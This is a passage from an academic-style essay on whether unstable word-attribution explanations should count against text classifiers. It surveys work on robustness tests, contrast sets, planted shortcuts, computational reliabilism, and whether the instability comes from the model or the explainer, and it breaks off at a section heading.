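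Stating the task matters because a model that is accurate on one task can be dangerous when used for another. One neural network, trained on hospital records, ranked pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. This was accurate, because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, which lowered their risk. But using the ranking to decide who could safely go home would have put them in great danger. Similarly, accurately predicting which comments a website's moderators will remove doesn't show that a classifier can identify abuse, since the moderators may have been unfair.

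### Explanations of single decisions

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* that current explanation methods are unlikely to achieve what people often hope for when a decision concerns an individual patient. Those hopes are that explanations will earn health workers' trust, show how a model reaches its decisions and reduce bias. Ghassemi and colleagues recommend rigorous internal and external validation as a more direct route to these goals, and they caution against requiring clinical models to be explainable. Internal validation uses held-back data from the same source as the training data, while external validation uses data from elsewhere, such as another hospital.

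According to Cinà and colleagues, explanations of individual cases are doubtful because users often can't tell whether an explanation is sensible for the case in front of them, and fall back on intuition. For instance, people tend to presume that the model focused on whatever they would have considered most important, according to Communications of the ACM. For philosophers of science, the worry is false understanding, which Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'* reports that Babic and colleagues call "ersatz understanding". Suppose an explainer highlights "waiting" in a complaint that a classifier marked as urgent. A reader will probably assume that the classifier recognized a customer's frustration, but it may have learned only that one busy department's complaints often contain the word.

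Cinà and colleagues reply that the objection applies mainly to images, because a single pixel means nothing by itself. A patient's glucose level has a clear meaning, so a doctor who sees that it drove a prediction can consider whether that makes sense. Words fall in between. "Glucose" means much the same in every record, but "clever" can be praise or sarcasm, and a word score doesn't indicate which meaning the classifier's prediction reflects.

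If users can't judge one explanation, they can hardly judge whether a change between explanations is serious. This supports the engineers on whether to accept a particular label. But a tester who compares thousands of explanations is studying the model in general, and Cinà and colleagues report that Ghassemi and colleagues accept that explanations can be useful for that. Their objection therefore doesn't rule out using the overall rate of instability as evidence about a model.

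### Computational reliabilism

Durán and Jongsma (2021) argue in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* that an explainer is as opaque as the algorithm it is meant to explain. If an opaque algorithm classifies a mole as cancerous and an explainer produces a heat map suggesting that colour and shape were decisive, the doctor needs a reason to believe that the heat map represents what the algorithm did. The explainer may have ignored relevant variables or grouped them misleadingly. Using a second explainer to explain the first would raise the same problem.

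Their alternative is computational reliabilism, which Durán and Formanek first developed for computer simulations. It holds that people are justified in believing a result if it comes from a process that gives trustworthy results most of the time. They don't need to see inside the process, but they do need evidence that it is reliable. Durán and Jongsma list four kinds:

- verification and validation, which compare the system's output with known solutions and with experimental data;
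- robustness analysis, which examines whether a result reflects the core features of a model or is an artefact, for example of a poor idealization;
- a history of successful and unsuccessful implementations;
- expert knowledge, including the judgement of the professionals who use the system.

"Robustness" in this list means more than giving the same label when a text is reworded. A synonym test could contribute to robustness analysis, but a model with only that evidence would not count as reliable. The evidence also has to come from the setting where the model will be used. Durán and Jongsma point out that Watson for Oncology, a system that recommends cancer treatments, was not equally reliable at a hospital in New York and one in Copenhagen.

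Their formal definition is less demanding than the list. It requires that a reliable system's next results be more likely to be trustworthy than those of an unreliable process that got its first results right by luck. It sets no minimum likelihood, so a system that calculates chemotherapy doses could meet the definition and still make far too many errors to be usable.

The objection to explainers is also weaker than it seems. If a process can earn trust without being transparent, as computational reliabilism holds, then so can an explainer. Testers could run it on classifiers whose workings they know and check whether it identifies the words those classifiers use. A good record on such tests would be a reason to believe its scores, just as a good record in diagnosis is a reason to believe a diagnosis.

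Durán and Jongsma do not dismiss explanations entirely, but their position is not quite consistent. They present computational reliabilism as an approach that doesn't require transparency, but later call transparency necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing reliability. In *Response to our reviewers*, they acknowledge that the commentators' main concerns included the merits of their approach as an alternative to transparency.

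They also distinguish between believing a result and acting on it. If a reliable algorithm reports that a premature baby has a raised risk of sepsis, a dangerous infection, doctors can accept the prediction and still disagree about what to do. Some would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, find some of Durán and Jongsma's arguments compelling but still see reasons for fear, focusing on this gap between justified belief and justified action. Similarly, a reliable label from a text classifier doesn't settle whether to delete a comment or reject a job application.

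### Explanations that are also measurements

LIME and Kernel SHAP derive their explanations from an approximate model, but leave-one-out occlusion computes its scores directly from the classifier's outputs.

Suppose a classifier gives "I love classical music" a 0.95 probability of being positive. Deleting "love" lowers the probability to 0.60 and deleting "classical" lowers it to 0.90, so the words score 0.35 and 0.05. When a tester changes "love" to "adore", the probability is still 0.94. But deleting "adore" now lowers it to 0.91 and deleting "classical" lowers it to 0.45, so those words score 0.03 and 0.49. These scores are exact. The positive label for the reworded sentence depends on "classical", because deleting that word would change the label.

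In this case, the robustness test and the explanation both measure the classifier directly, but on different texts, so the engineers can't favor the test for being more direct. They can still reply that customers write whole sentences, so the label for "I adore music" with a word missing matters little in practice. That reply is reasonable, but it depends on which texts the classifier will receive in use. If customers often write in fragments, the occlusion scores may be the more relevant evidence.

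Integrated gradients also calculates exactly what its formula specifies, apart from small numerical errors. But the points between the baseline and the real text usually don't correspond to anything a person could write, so it is doubtful that the classifier's behaviour at those points shows how it behaves on ordinary text.

### A robust classifier with a shortcut

The engineers' first premise also needs scrutiny, because stable labels don't show that the model labels the right texts correctly. Suppose a toxicity classifier, which flags abusive comments, marks a comment as toxic if it contains a word from a list of insults or the word "Muslim". It learned this rule from data in which most comments that mentioned Muslims were abusive. The test set has 1,000 comments, of which 100 mention Muslims and 90 of those are abusive. If the classifier labels everything else correctly, its only errors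 are the 10 non-abusive comments that mention Muslims, and its accuracy is 99%.

If the perturbation set allows three substitutes each for "neighbours", "brought" and "soup", the harmless comment "My Muslim neighbours brought us soup" has 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 versions, including the original. "Muslim" has no synonym on the list, so it appears in all 64, and the classifier marks every one as toxic. If no permitted swap anywhere in the test set adds or removes a listed insult, no swap changes a label, and the classifier is perfectly robust. It also scores 99% on Jia and colleagues' stricter measure, which counts whether the labels are correct as well, even though it gets every harmless comment about Muslims wrong.

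A mathematical proof of robustness would not help, because it would cover the same 64 versions. The shortcut lies outside the perturbation set, so a more thorough synonym search would never reveal it.

This example counts against trusting robustness alone, but it doesn't show that unstable explanations are a good warning. Leave-one-out occlusion would rank "Muslim" first in all 64 versions, because the model still labels the comment toxic when any other word is deleted, so a stability test would not detect the problem. Someone reading the explanation might notice the shortcut, but how often people do is an empirical question.

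### Labels that should have changed

A classifier can also be too resistant to change. "The film was good" and "The film was not good" differ by one word, but a sentiment classifier should give them different labels. If it labels both positive, it satisfies f(x′) = f(x) but is wrong about the second sentence. A careless robustness test can reward this mistake. For example, the Workday team's word deletions could remove a "not" and reverse a sentence's meaning, in which case a model that kept its label would be wrong.

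*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) presents a test for this kind of error. Experts make small edits to texts from a test set, usually changing the correct label, and the edited versions form a contrast set. In one negative film review, the gags are "copious" but the film "fails miserably" to create any meaningful connection with the audience. In the edited version, the gags are "hilarious" and the film creates a deep connection, so the correct label is positive. Most other words stay the same, so it is hard for a model to succeed by relying on incidental features of the review.

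Such features can make ordinary test scores misleading. Gardner and colleagues cite a dataset of sentence pairs in which a model must decide whether one sentence follows from the other. In both the training and test data, the words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never appear in pairs where one sentence follows from the other. A model can therefore gain accuracy by spotting these words, without learning how the sentences relate. Edits that keep the words but change the correct answer can expose this shortcut.

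Gardner and colleagues built contrast sets for ten datasets, covering tasks such as sentiment analysis, reading comprehension and visual reasoning. Models performed worse on them than on the original test sets, by up to 25%. They also define a strict measure, contrast consistency, which requires a model to label every text in a contrast set correctly. A model that is right 90% of the time and makes its errors independently would pass only about 66% of contrast sets with four texts (0.9⁴). A low consistency score is therefore evidence of a particular weakness with small changes in meaning only if it is lower than we would expect from the model's ordinary accuracy.

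These figures come from models available in 2020 and don't show how often the much larger language models of 2026 make the same errors. But for any model, a robustness test that uses only meaning-preserving edits cannot detect a failure to respond when the meaning changes.

### Why more robustness can produce more of these errors

Trying to avoid both faults by training a model to be more robust and then checking it on contrast sets can backfire. A model makes a sensitivity error when a small change alters its label but not the correct one, and an invariance error when a small change alters the correct label but not the model's. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) show that training against sensitivity errors can cause invariance errors if the measure of a "small" change doesn't match the meaning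 of the input.

One way to measure how much a text has changed is to count the changed words. Deleting "not" from "The film was not good" changes one word and reverses the meaning, while replacing the whole sentence with "I disliked this movie" changes almost every word but preserves the judgement. A limit of one changed word therefore allows the reversal and excludes the paraphrase. Raising the limit enough to include the paraphrase would also allow more reversals. A model trained to keep its label for every text within the limit would learn to mislabel those reversals.

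Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a measure that avoids the problem is as hard as solving the classification task. With an ideal measure, every text would be closer to all texts with the same correct label than to any text with a different one. A developer could then classify any new text correctly by comparing it with one example of each label and choosing the label of the nearest example.

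The experiments used images of handwritten digits, altered slightly so that people would see a different digit. On ordinary images, an undefended network and five networks designed to resist small changes all agreed with people 99% of the time. On images where changing a few pixels had altered the digit people saw, the undefended network agreed with people 80% of the time, and the five defended networks between 27% and 58%. Two of the five were designed to resist changes other than altering a few pixels, so their results don't contradict their designers' claims.

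One model had a certificate, a proof that it would label at least 87% of the test images correctly under any change of up to 0.4 in each pixel. Tramèr and colleagues altered 100 images within that limit, and the model gave 96 of them their original label. But people saw a different digit in many of the altered images, and the model agreed with people on only 63% of them (the paper also gives this figure as 60%) and on 12% of 50 images that a researcher altered by hand. The proof was mathematically correct, but it assumed that changes within the limit would not alter the correct label.

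A simplified version of their theoretical example shows how training for robustness can favour a shortcut. Each input has two numbers. The first is +½ or −½, and its sign always gives the correct label. The second is +1 or −1, and its sign matches the correct label 95% of the time in the collected data but only 50.5% of the time elsewhere. An attacker can change each number by up to 0.99. This is enough to turn +½ into −0.49, so a model that uses the first number is not robust. But the attacker can lower +1 only to 0.01, so it cannot flip the second number's sign. A model that uses the second number is therefore robust and 95% accurate on the collected data, but barely better than chance elsewhere. Training against this attacker would favour the second number, the shortcut, because its sign survives the attack.

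The experiments do not show how common the effect is in text. Robustness tests for text often use lists of permitted substitutes. Substitutes from a carefully checked list of synonyms should rarely change the meaning, but such a list covers a smaller range of rewordings. Developers can also add training examples that vary features known to be irrelevant. When Tramèr and colleagues slightly rotated and shifted the digits during training, the models agreed with people more often on the altered images, but those trained to resist large changes still did worse than an undefended model.

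### Finding these faults without explanations

The engineers can accept all of this and reply that the remedy is better testing of behaviour. Replacing "Muslim" with "Christian", "French" or "elderly" would change the toxicity classifier's label and expose the shortcut. Contrast sets would expose a classifier that ignores negation. Neither test requires an explainer, and they do not necessarily take much work. Gardner and colleagues estimate that about a person-week can produce around 1,000 good examples for many datasets. They also found large drops in performance without explaining any individual prediction, which supports the engineers' reply.

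The reply is convincing about how to confirm a suspected fault. If someone suspects that a classifier relies on a group name, changing the name and observing the label gives better evidence than any word score. The reply is less convincing about how to discover a fault that nobody suspects. Gardner and colleagues do not expect even experts to think of every gap in a dataset. They write that contrast sets have "only negative predictive power", meaning that they can show that a model is wrong near a given text but can't confirm that it is right. The same is true of ordinary test sets and search-based robustness tests.

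External validation can find some unsuspected faults, because people can check a random sample of real cases and read the errors. If the toxicity classifier wrongly flags one comment in 100, a sample of 500 should contain about five such errors, and a reader may well notice that all five mention Muslims. But if the fault affects one comment in 10,000, a sample of 1,000 has less than a 10% chance of including one. A 95% chance would require about 30,000 comments. For a small minority group, the sample might never be large enough unless someone already knew to look for comments about that group.

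Explanations could contribute to evaluation even if they are unreliable. Cinà and colleagues call the choice between thorough evaluation and explanation a false dichotomy. They suggest that clinicians who notice an implausible reason for a single prediction can report it for wider investigation, and that developers can discard implausible models before starting a trial. Early warnings would be valuable because trials are slow and expensive, and their participants often differ from the patients doctors treat. For a text classifier, if an explanation ranks a strange word highest, a tester could write a new contrast set or check a neglected group. If the classifier passes the new tests, the engineers have a good reason to keep trusting its labels for the cases those tests cover.

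## The case for letting an unstable explanation count against the model

Engineers who trust tested behaviour can treat an odd explanation as a suggestion for another test, but Chen and Ji give it more weight. They argue that a robust model makes "the same predictions (what) based on the same reasons (how)". A classifier whose reasons change with the wording fails this standard, even if its labels stay the same.

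### Three models and two reviews

In the film-review example, Chen and Ji compare three classifiers on a favourable review and its reworded version, using integrated gradients to score the words.

- Model A changes its label to negative, and its explanation changes completely.
- Model B labels both versions positive, but its most important word changes from "clever" to "cinema".
- Model C labels both versions positive, and its explanations are consistent.

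Model A would fail a robustness test on this pair of texts, while Models B and C would pass. Only Model C also correctly labels the negative review in which "pesky" replaces "dull", a swap that makes Model B predict the wrong label.

Chen and Ji argue that a model can label an altered review correctly without learning that the new word means the same as the old one. It may then mislabel another text that contains the new word if the surrounding words give it less help.

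The argument against Model B has six steps:

1. Model B gives the correct label to a review and to a reworded version of it.
2. Its explanations for the two versions rank different words highest.
3. The explanations accurately report which words Model B relied on.
4. Therefore Model B relied on different words for two texts that mean the same.
5. A model that does this will probably mislabel some other text, where the words it relies on are misleading.
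6. Therefore the changed explanation counts against Model B, even though both labels were correct.

The argument depends most on step 3, which Chen and Ji don't defend because they set aside whether the explainer can be trusted. Other researchers see the same kind of instability and blame the explainer instead of the model. *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (2021) describes a common test that assumes a reliable explainer will give similar scores to similar texts with the same predicted label. Sinha and colleagues reasoned this way when they concluded that integrated gradients and LIME were fragile. But an explanation could change because of the model, the explainer or both, and nobody can tell which from the change alone.

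Step 5 is also weaker than it looks, because it matters which words the model relied on. Few people would worry if the top word had changed from "clever" to "delightful", since both are good reasons to call a review positive. "Cinema" is alarming because it expresses no opinion, and it would have alarmed a tester who read only the second explanation. Comparing the two explanations is useful because a tester who read only the first, with "clever" at the top, would have been reassured.

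Chen and Ji also give an example from their experiments. An older type of network, given ordinary adversarial training, labelled "jacquot's tosca is a treat" positive and kept the label when "cure" replaced "treat", but the top-ranked word changed from "treat" to "is". The change may not be a flaw in Model B, because "cure" is a synonym for "treat" only in the medical sense. Calling a film a cure may or may not be praise, so it's unclear which word a good model should have relied on.

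### Irrelevant words in an accurate classifier

The idea that explanations can expose faults that test scores miss predates Chen and Ji's argument. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and explanations showed that it relied on "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from the headers of newsgroup posts. Deleting the headers didn't help, because the classifier then relied on the names of people who posted often. The held-out posts came from the same newsgroups and contained the same headers and names, so the classifier could score well on them despite the fault.

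To see how much the irrelevant words mattered, Ribeiro and colleagues collected 819 web pages on each subject from outside the newsgroups. They compared the original classifier with one trained on data from which they had removed many of those words by hand.

| Classifier | Accuracy on held-out posts | Accuracy on web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned | 88.6% | 69.0% |

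The original classifier was only slightly better than chance on the web pages, since guessing would be right on half of them. Anyone who chose between the two classifiers by held-out accuracy would have picked the wrong one.

Ribeiro and colleagues then asked paid workers on Mechanical Turk which classifier would do better in the real world. The participants knew the basics of religion but were not experts in machine learning. Each saw both classifiers' explanations side by side for six posts, with at most six words per explanation. The explanations came either from LIME or from a simpler method that removes the most influential words until the label changes. The researchers chose the posts either at random or with an algorithm that looks for a varied set covering the most important words, and recruited 100 people for each combination. The participants were good at choosing the better classifier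 in every case, and did best with LIME and the varied posts.

In a follow-up, similar participants marked words for deletion from the worse classifier, spending an average of 3.6 minutes on each round. After three rounds, the retrained classifiers did much better on the web pages, which the participants had never seen.

Reading a sample of a model's errors may not be enough for people to find faults they don't already suspect. Ribeiro and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on the same newsgroup data in which participants looked at many errors and still didn't notice the problem. The explanations revealed it by listing the offending words.

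The study supports reading explanations, but it did not examine instability. Nobody reworded a post or compared two explanations of the same post. The participants succeeded by recognizing that words like "Posting" have nothing to do with religion, and an explanation that ranked "Posting" first under every rewording would have helped them just as much.

Reading the explanations has its own risks. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* describes a 92% accurate classifier that separated posts about electronics from posts about cryptography. For one post, LIME selected "crypto", "sternlight" and "netcom" in every trial, which the paper describes as relevant words that make the model seem very credible. For another post, the selected words were uninformative. So the model's apparent credibility depended on which post the tester read. Even in the first post, "sternlight" looks like a surname and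 Netcom was an internet provider, so those words may be the same kind of shortcut as the names in the religion data.

### Faults that nobody suspects

A person who reads "Posting" in an explanation can see the shortcut, but testers usually don't know what the shortcut is or which inputs contain it. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this problem with image classifiers that estimated bone age from X-rays of hands, classified X-rays of knees and identified breeds of dog.

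Adebayo and colleagues planted a shortcut in the training images for one class, such as a hospital tag on the X-rays of children who had not reached puberty. The other shortcuts were a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. They then added the shortcut to images that the classifier had assigned to other classes. If this switched the prediction to the shortcut's class more than 85% of the time, they called the model spurious. If it did so less than 10% of the time for every shortcut and class, they called the model normal. The explanations included integrated gradients and three related methods, which scored the parts of each image. The researchers compared explanations using a measure of visual similarity on which 1 means identical and two random images score far below 0.1.

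With the tag on hand X-rays, the results for integrated gradients were as follows:

| Comparison | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Spurious model on tagged images, compared with an ideal explanation that highlights only the tag | 0.67 |
| Normal model on tagged images, compared with the same ideal explanation | 0.46 |
| Spurious model and normal model, both on untagged images | 0.35 |

The first row shows that the explanation highlighted the tag when the model relied on it. The second row is a false alarm, because the explanation also highlighted the tag considerably when the model ignored it. The third row represents a tester who has only untagged images. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the explanations do not reveal the fault there. By their own rule of thumb, 0.35 is weak similarity, so the two models' explanations did differ. But a tester who has only the spurious model can't make that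 comparison, and two normal models might differ just as much. All the methods struggled with the blurred background.

Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers told one randomly chosen group about possible shortcuts and did not tell the other. Some participants saw only predictions. Others also saw SmoothGrad scores, scores from TCAV (which measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user has named), or the training images with the most influence on the prediction. The median ratings for the spurious model were:

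| Explanation shown | Not told about shortcuts | Told about shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 |

Only the people who knew about possible shortcuts and saw TCAV scores rejected the model. Among people who didn't know, every kind of explanation lowered the median rating from 4 to 3, which is more cautious but not a rejection. SmoothGrad and TCAV helped these people tell the models apart, because their median rating of a normal model stayed at 4. The influential training images lowered the normal model's rating to 3 as well, so they made people doubt both models.

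The result is disputed. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to evaluate explainers when the shortcut is unknown, and argues that some explainers may be effective. Shortcuts may also be easier to spot in text than in images, because a word is easier to recognize as irrelevant than a blurred background. Bastings and colleagues, whom Adebayo and colleagues cite, ran a similar experiment on text and found that an explainer's success depended on the task, the shortcut and the dataset.

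An attribution can still only score words that are in the text. If none of a tester's comments mention Muslims, no explanation will show that a toxicity classifier relies on the word "Muslim", however many times the tester rewords the comments.

Explanations work better when testers use them to choose which changes to try. *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (Chen and Besenk, 2026) tested small models, of up to about 500 million parameters, trained to classify film reviews, news stories and software issue reports. In one kind of test, an explainer finds the word with the most influence on the label, and a language model removes it or replaces it with a milder one. For example, "The acting was superb, but the plot was weak" becomes "The acting was good, but the plot was weak". Another kind inserts distracting words taken from texts that the classifier got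 wrong. Automatic checks then discard versions that seem to change the meaning or read unnaturally.

The guided tests found 2.3 times as many verified failures as simpler rules for altering text. They also exposed recurring shortcuts, such as relying too much on names and formatting. Human annotators judged that the original label was still correct for most of the altered texts that passed the checks. But one of the paper's examples changes "It provides a fresh perspective" to "It provides a fresh, albeit terrible, perspective", where a change of label would be reasonable. Like Ribeiro and colleagues, Chen and Besenk used single explanations rather than changes between explanations. They also counted a failure only when the label changed, so the evidence against the model came from its behaviour.

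### Whether instability goes with errors

An unstable explanation should count against a model only if instability is more common in models or texts where errors are more likely. There is some reason to expect this. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) notes that models invariant to small transformations of their input tend to generalize better to new data. But it also describes detecting failures to generalize as a significant challenge for current interpretability methods.

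Marjanović, Augenstein and Lioma (2024), in *Investigating the Impact of Model Instability on Explanations and Uncertainty*, provide the most relevant evidence on text classifiers. They trained five language models, including BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, to classify film reviews, tweets and hate speech. They then added seven kinds of noise to the test texts, altering between 5% and 95% of the words. The noise ranged from realistic changes, such as synonyms and typos, to drastic ones, such as replacing words with a blank marker or writing "artful" as "@r7ful". They explained the predictions with four gradient-based methods to avoid the extra uncertainty of methods like LIME, which approximate the model.

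Marjanović and colleagues measured the stability of explanations by correlating the word scores before and after altering 5% of the words. The kinds of noise that disturbed the explanations most also tended to lower accuracy most, while synonyms and keyboard slips had small effects on both. Explanations were also less stable on the hate speech data, where accuracy was lower. Stability sometimes reflected a loss of accuracy better than the model's own uncertainty did. When words were written in the "@r7ful" style, BERT's accuracy fell steeply and integrated gradients became noticeably less stable, but the model's uncertainty barely rose. The researchers therefore suggest that unstable explanations could indicate poor performance when there are no correct labels to check against.

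This supports Chen and Ji's position, with two limits. First, the pattern holds across kinds of noise, models and datasets, but Marjanović and colleagues did not test whether a large change in the explanation of one text predicts an error on that text or a later one. Second, the most disruptive noise often made the models wrong, so these were not cases where the models' labels stayed the same. A tester with labelled examples would have seen the drop in accuracy directly.

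How well instability signals a weakness in the model also depends on the explainer. SmoothGrad was fairly stable under every kind of noise, but its stability did not track the models' weaknesses the way the stability of integrated gradients did, perhaps because its averaging smooths away the informative changes. Integrated gradients had this advantage only on the smaller models, and none of the models had more than a billion parameters.

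Marjanović and colleagues also checked whether explanations are less plausible when a model is uncertain, measuring plausibility by how well each explanation matched the words that human annotators had marked as important. Among correct predictions, including those on noisy texts, the correlation between uncertainty and plausibility ranged from −0.38 to almost zero for film reviews, from 0.12 to 0.17 for tweets, and from 0.10 to 0.45 for hate speech. So on two of the three datasets, greater uncertainty went with slightly or moderately more plausible explanations, and a tester can't use uncertainty and plausibility as substitutes for each other.

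Some of Chen and Ji's own results also count against a simple link between robustness and stable explanations. Ordinary adversarial training raised BERT's accuracy under attack on news stories from 12% to 31%, while the rank correlation between its explanations fell from 0.39 to 0.25. In other cases the two measures rose together.

### Unstable reasons in language models

Studies of generative language models come closer to testing whether instability predicts individual errors, but they measure a different kind of instability. *Cycles of Thought* (2024) uses the stability of a model's own written explanations to estimate how much confidence its answer deserves. On every dataset, this separated GPT-4 Turbo's correct answers from its incorrect ones better than the other methods tested. With the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, it was better on average but not on two of the datasets. This is good evidence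 that unstable explanations can be a sign that a particular answer is wrong. But the model wrote these explanations itself, so the result doesn't show that unstable word scores would work as well.

*I May Not Have Articulated Myself Clearly* (2026) measures instability in a model's output probabilities as it reasons towards an answer. Accuracy fell as instability rose, but the signal was weak. In random pairs of one wrong and one right answer, the wrong answer had the higher instability about 61% of the time for a small Qwen model and 67% for a small Llama model, where guessing would give 50%. In one setting tested, most errors came from reasoning that was stable but wrong, and the link between instability and errors weakened or reversed.

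A changed self-explanation can also reveal a fault directly. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) compares models' answers to variants of the same question. A model asked whether film X came out before film Y, and then whether Y came out before X, can answer "yes" both times by giving a different release date for the same film. The paper found such changes of fact to be among the most common forms of unfaithfulness. Here the changed reasons are at fault, because no film has two first release dates. But the answer should have changed too, so a contrast set would also catch the error. In a less common pattern, the models gave identical reasoning for both questions and failed to reverse the answer, so a stability test would have missed the error.

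A stable explanation doesn't guarantee sound reasoning either. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) reports a field experiment in which language models took a graduate economics exam. An irrelevant passage corrupted the models' reasoning, but their explanations stayed coherent and their answers consistent, so a reader would have seen little sign of confusion.

### A warning that doesn't depend on faithfulness

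Chen and Ji's argument depends on explanations accurately reflecting the model's reasons, but explanations can provide a useful warning even when they don't. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small networks to judge strings of brackets. In the training data, each string either had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and was correctly nested, or had neither property. A network could therefore get nearly everything right by counting brackets or by checking the nesting. The two rules give different answers for the string "())(", which has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but is incorrectly nested.

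The researchers examined the networks' attention on familiar strings. Networks whose attention tracked the nesting in certain ways usually followed the nesting rule on new strings too. But when the researchers disabled the parts that produced these attention patterns, they found that some of those parts had made the networks less likely to follow the rule. The patterns predicted the behaviour without causing it.

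Unstable explanations could be useful in the same way. If classifiers with unstable explanations usually made more errors later, testers would have reason to worry about instability even if the explanations were inaccurate. Showing this would require a similar experiment, in which researchers measure how stable the explanations are for many text classifiers that are equally robust on the tested changes, then see which classifiers fail on new kinds of text. Li and colleagues measured attention patterns, not stability, so their result only suggests that the experiment is worth running.

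### A reason to investigate

The value of a warning also depends on how often it occurs when nothing is wrong. Suppose a classifier has a hidden weakness on 50 of 1,000 texts, and a small edit changes the top word in 40 of those 50. That rate is a generous assumption, and none of these studies measured it. In *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems*, BERT's top word changed in about 47% of the cases where its label stayed the same. At that rate, the top word would change in about 470 of the 1,000 texts, and only 40 of them, or 8.5%, would involve the weakness, compared with 5% of texts picked at random. At the 7.5% rate for the largest Llama model, the top word would change in only 75 texts, and more than half of them would involve the weakness.

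A changed explanation is a better warning when the model's explanations seldom change, or when the type of edit seldom changes them. For BERT and RoBERTa, the explanation's top word changed only about 3% of the time after random synonym swaps, so a change after a careful synonym swap deserves more attention than one after a deleted word.

If instability is only weakly tied to failure, it is a reason to investigate a model but not to reject it. With Model B, the changed explanation suggests two tests: adding "cinema" to negative reviews, and replacing "dull" with "pesky" in several contexts. If the model mislabels the edited texts, those errors are good evidence against it, and the explanation was useful because it led the testers to them. If the model labels them correctly, the testers have less reason to suspect the model and more reason to check the explainer.

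## Whether the instability comes from the model or the explainer

Chen and Ji blame the model when the most important word in a film review changes from "clever" to "cinema", whereas Sinha and colleagues blame the explainers for similar changes. Bove, Laugel and colleagues (2024) found the same split in *Why do explanations fail?*, their review of how explanations go wrong. Some studies they cite treat an unstable explanation as a technical fault in the explainer. Others attribute it to a model whose behaviour changes abruptly between similar inputs, in which case a faithful explanation has to change too. They add that the inputs users consider similar may not be the ones the model treats as similar.

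People who hold the third position refuse to take either side until someone has found the source. Their argument has four steps:

1. An explanation can change because the model handled the two texts differently, because the explainer added variation of its own, or for both reasons.
2. The change is evidence about the model only to the extent that the model caused it.
3. The change alone doesn't reveal what caused it.
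4. Therefore testers should neither count the change against the model nor dismiss it until further tests identify the source.

This conclusion applies only to the explanations. An engineer who has checked the model's labels on thousands of rewordings can rely on them within the tested range, even without knowing whether the instability comes from the model or the explainer. But a company that also has to give reasons, for example to a job applicant it turned down, can't rely on the explanations yet.

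The argument also assumes that the model's contribution and the explainer's can be separated. A simple function shows why this is sometimes difficult.

### A robust model with an unstable gradient

Suppose a classifier's input is a single number x, and the probability it gives to "positive" is

f(x) = 0.9 + 0.02 sin(100x).

The label is "positive" whenever the probability is above 0.5. The probability always lies between 0.88 and 0.92, so no change to x can alter the label, and the model is perfectly robust. But the slope of the function is 2 cos(100x), which is 2 at x = 0 and about −2 at x = 0.031. A gradient explainer would therefore show that raising x makes "positive" more likely at the first point and less likely at the second. Both explanations are correct for very small changes in x.

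The slope is large because it depends on the wave's height multiplied by its frequency, here 0.02 × 100. A robustness test limits only the height. A wave half as high and four times as frequent would be even further from changing the label, but its slope would be twice as large.

To see what this does to a ranking, add a second input y that really matters:

f(x, y) = 0.7 + 0.02 sin(100x) + 0.2y, with y = 1.

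The gradient for y is always 0.2, while the gradient for x can be anything from −2 to 2. The gradient for x is larger in magnitude at about 94% of points, and y ranks first at the rest, so a small change in x can change the top feature. Integrated gradients, with a baseline of zero for both inputs, gives y a score of 0.2 and x a score of at most 0.02, so y always ranks first. The stability of this robust model's explanations therefore depends on the explainer.

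It's hard to say whether the model or the explainer is at fault here. The ripple is a real property of the model, but it hardly affects the output, and the plain gradient makes x look more important than y. SmoothGrad was a response to this kind of problem. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) describes how it smooths out local fluctuations in the gradient by averaging over noisy copies of the input. If the noise added to x has a standard deviation of 0.03, averaging over enough copies shrinks the range of x's slope from ±2 to about ±0.02, and y ranks first again. Averaging could also hide a fluctuation that matters, as the results of Marjanović and colleagues suggested.

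The example shows that a robust model can have an unstable gradient, but not how often real text classifiers do. That takes experiments.

### Noise before the model and noise after it

Tang and colleagues tested whether the model or the explainer causes the instability. Changing the input text affects both, so they left the text alone and added noise to the model's output probabilities, which affects only the explainer. The explainer would be the likely cause if the explanations changed as much as they do when the input changes, and the model would be if they stayed the same.

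They trained a convolutional network, an LSTM (an older type of network that reads words in sequence) and BERT as classifiers on IMDB, SST-2, AG News and TREC, a set of questions sorted into six types. Accuracy ranged from 81% to 97%. The explainers were LIME, Kernel SHAP and Sample Shapley, another method that estimates Shapley values from a sample.

The researchers added random noise to either the input word embeddings, with a variance of 0.05, 0.1, 0.15 or 0.2, or the output probabilities, with a variance of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. They chose these values so that each level of input noise would leave the classifier about as accurate as the matching level of output noise. They compared the resulting explanations with the originals using Kendall's tau and the overlap between the top five words.

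On IMDB, Kendall's tau fell clearly for all three explainers as the input noise increased, but tau and the top five words stayed the same as the output noise increased. The other three datasets showed similar patterns. Tang and colleagues conclude that the model is more likely to be the primary source of unstable explanations, and that the instability in earlier studies, including the one by Sinha and colleagues, is unlikely to come from the explainers.

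### Whether output noise could have changed the rankings

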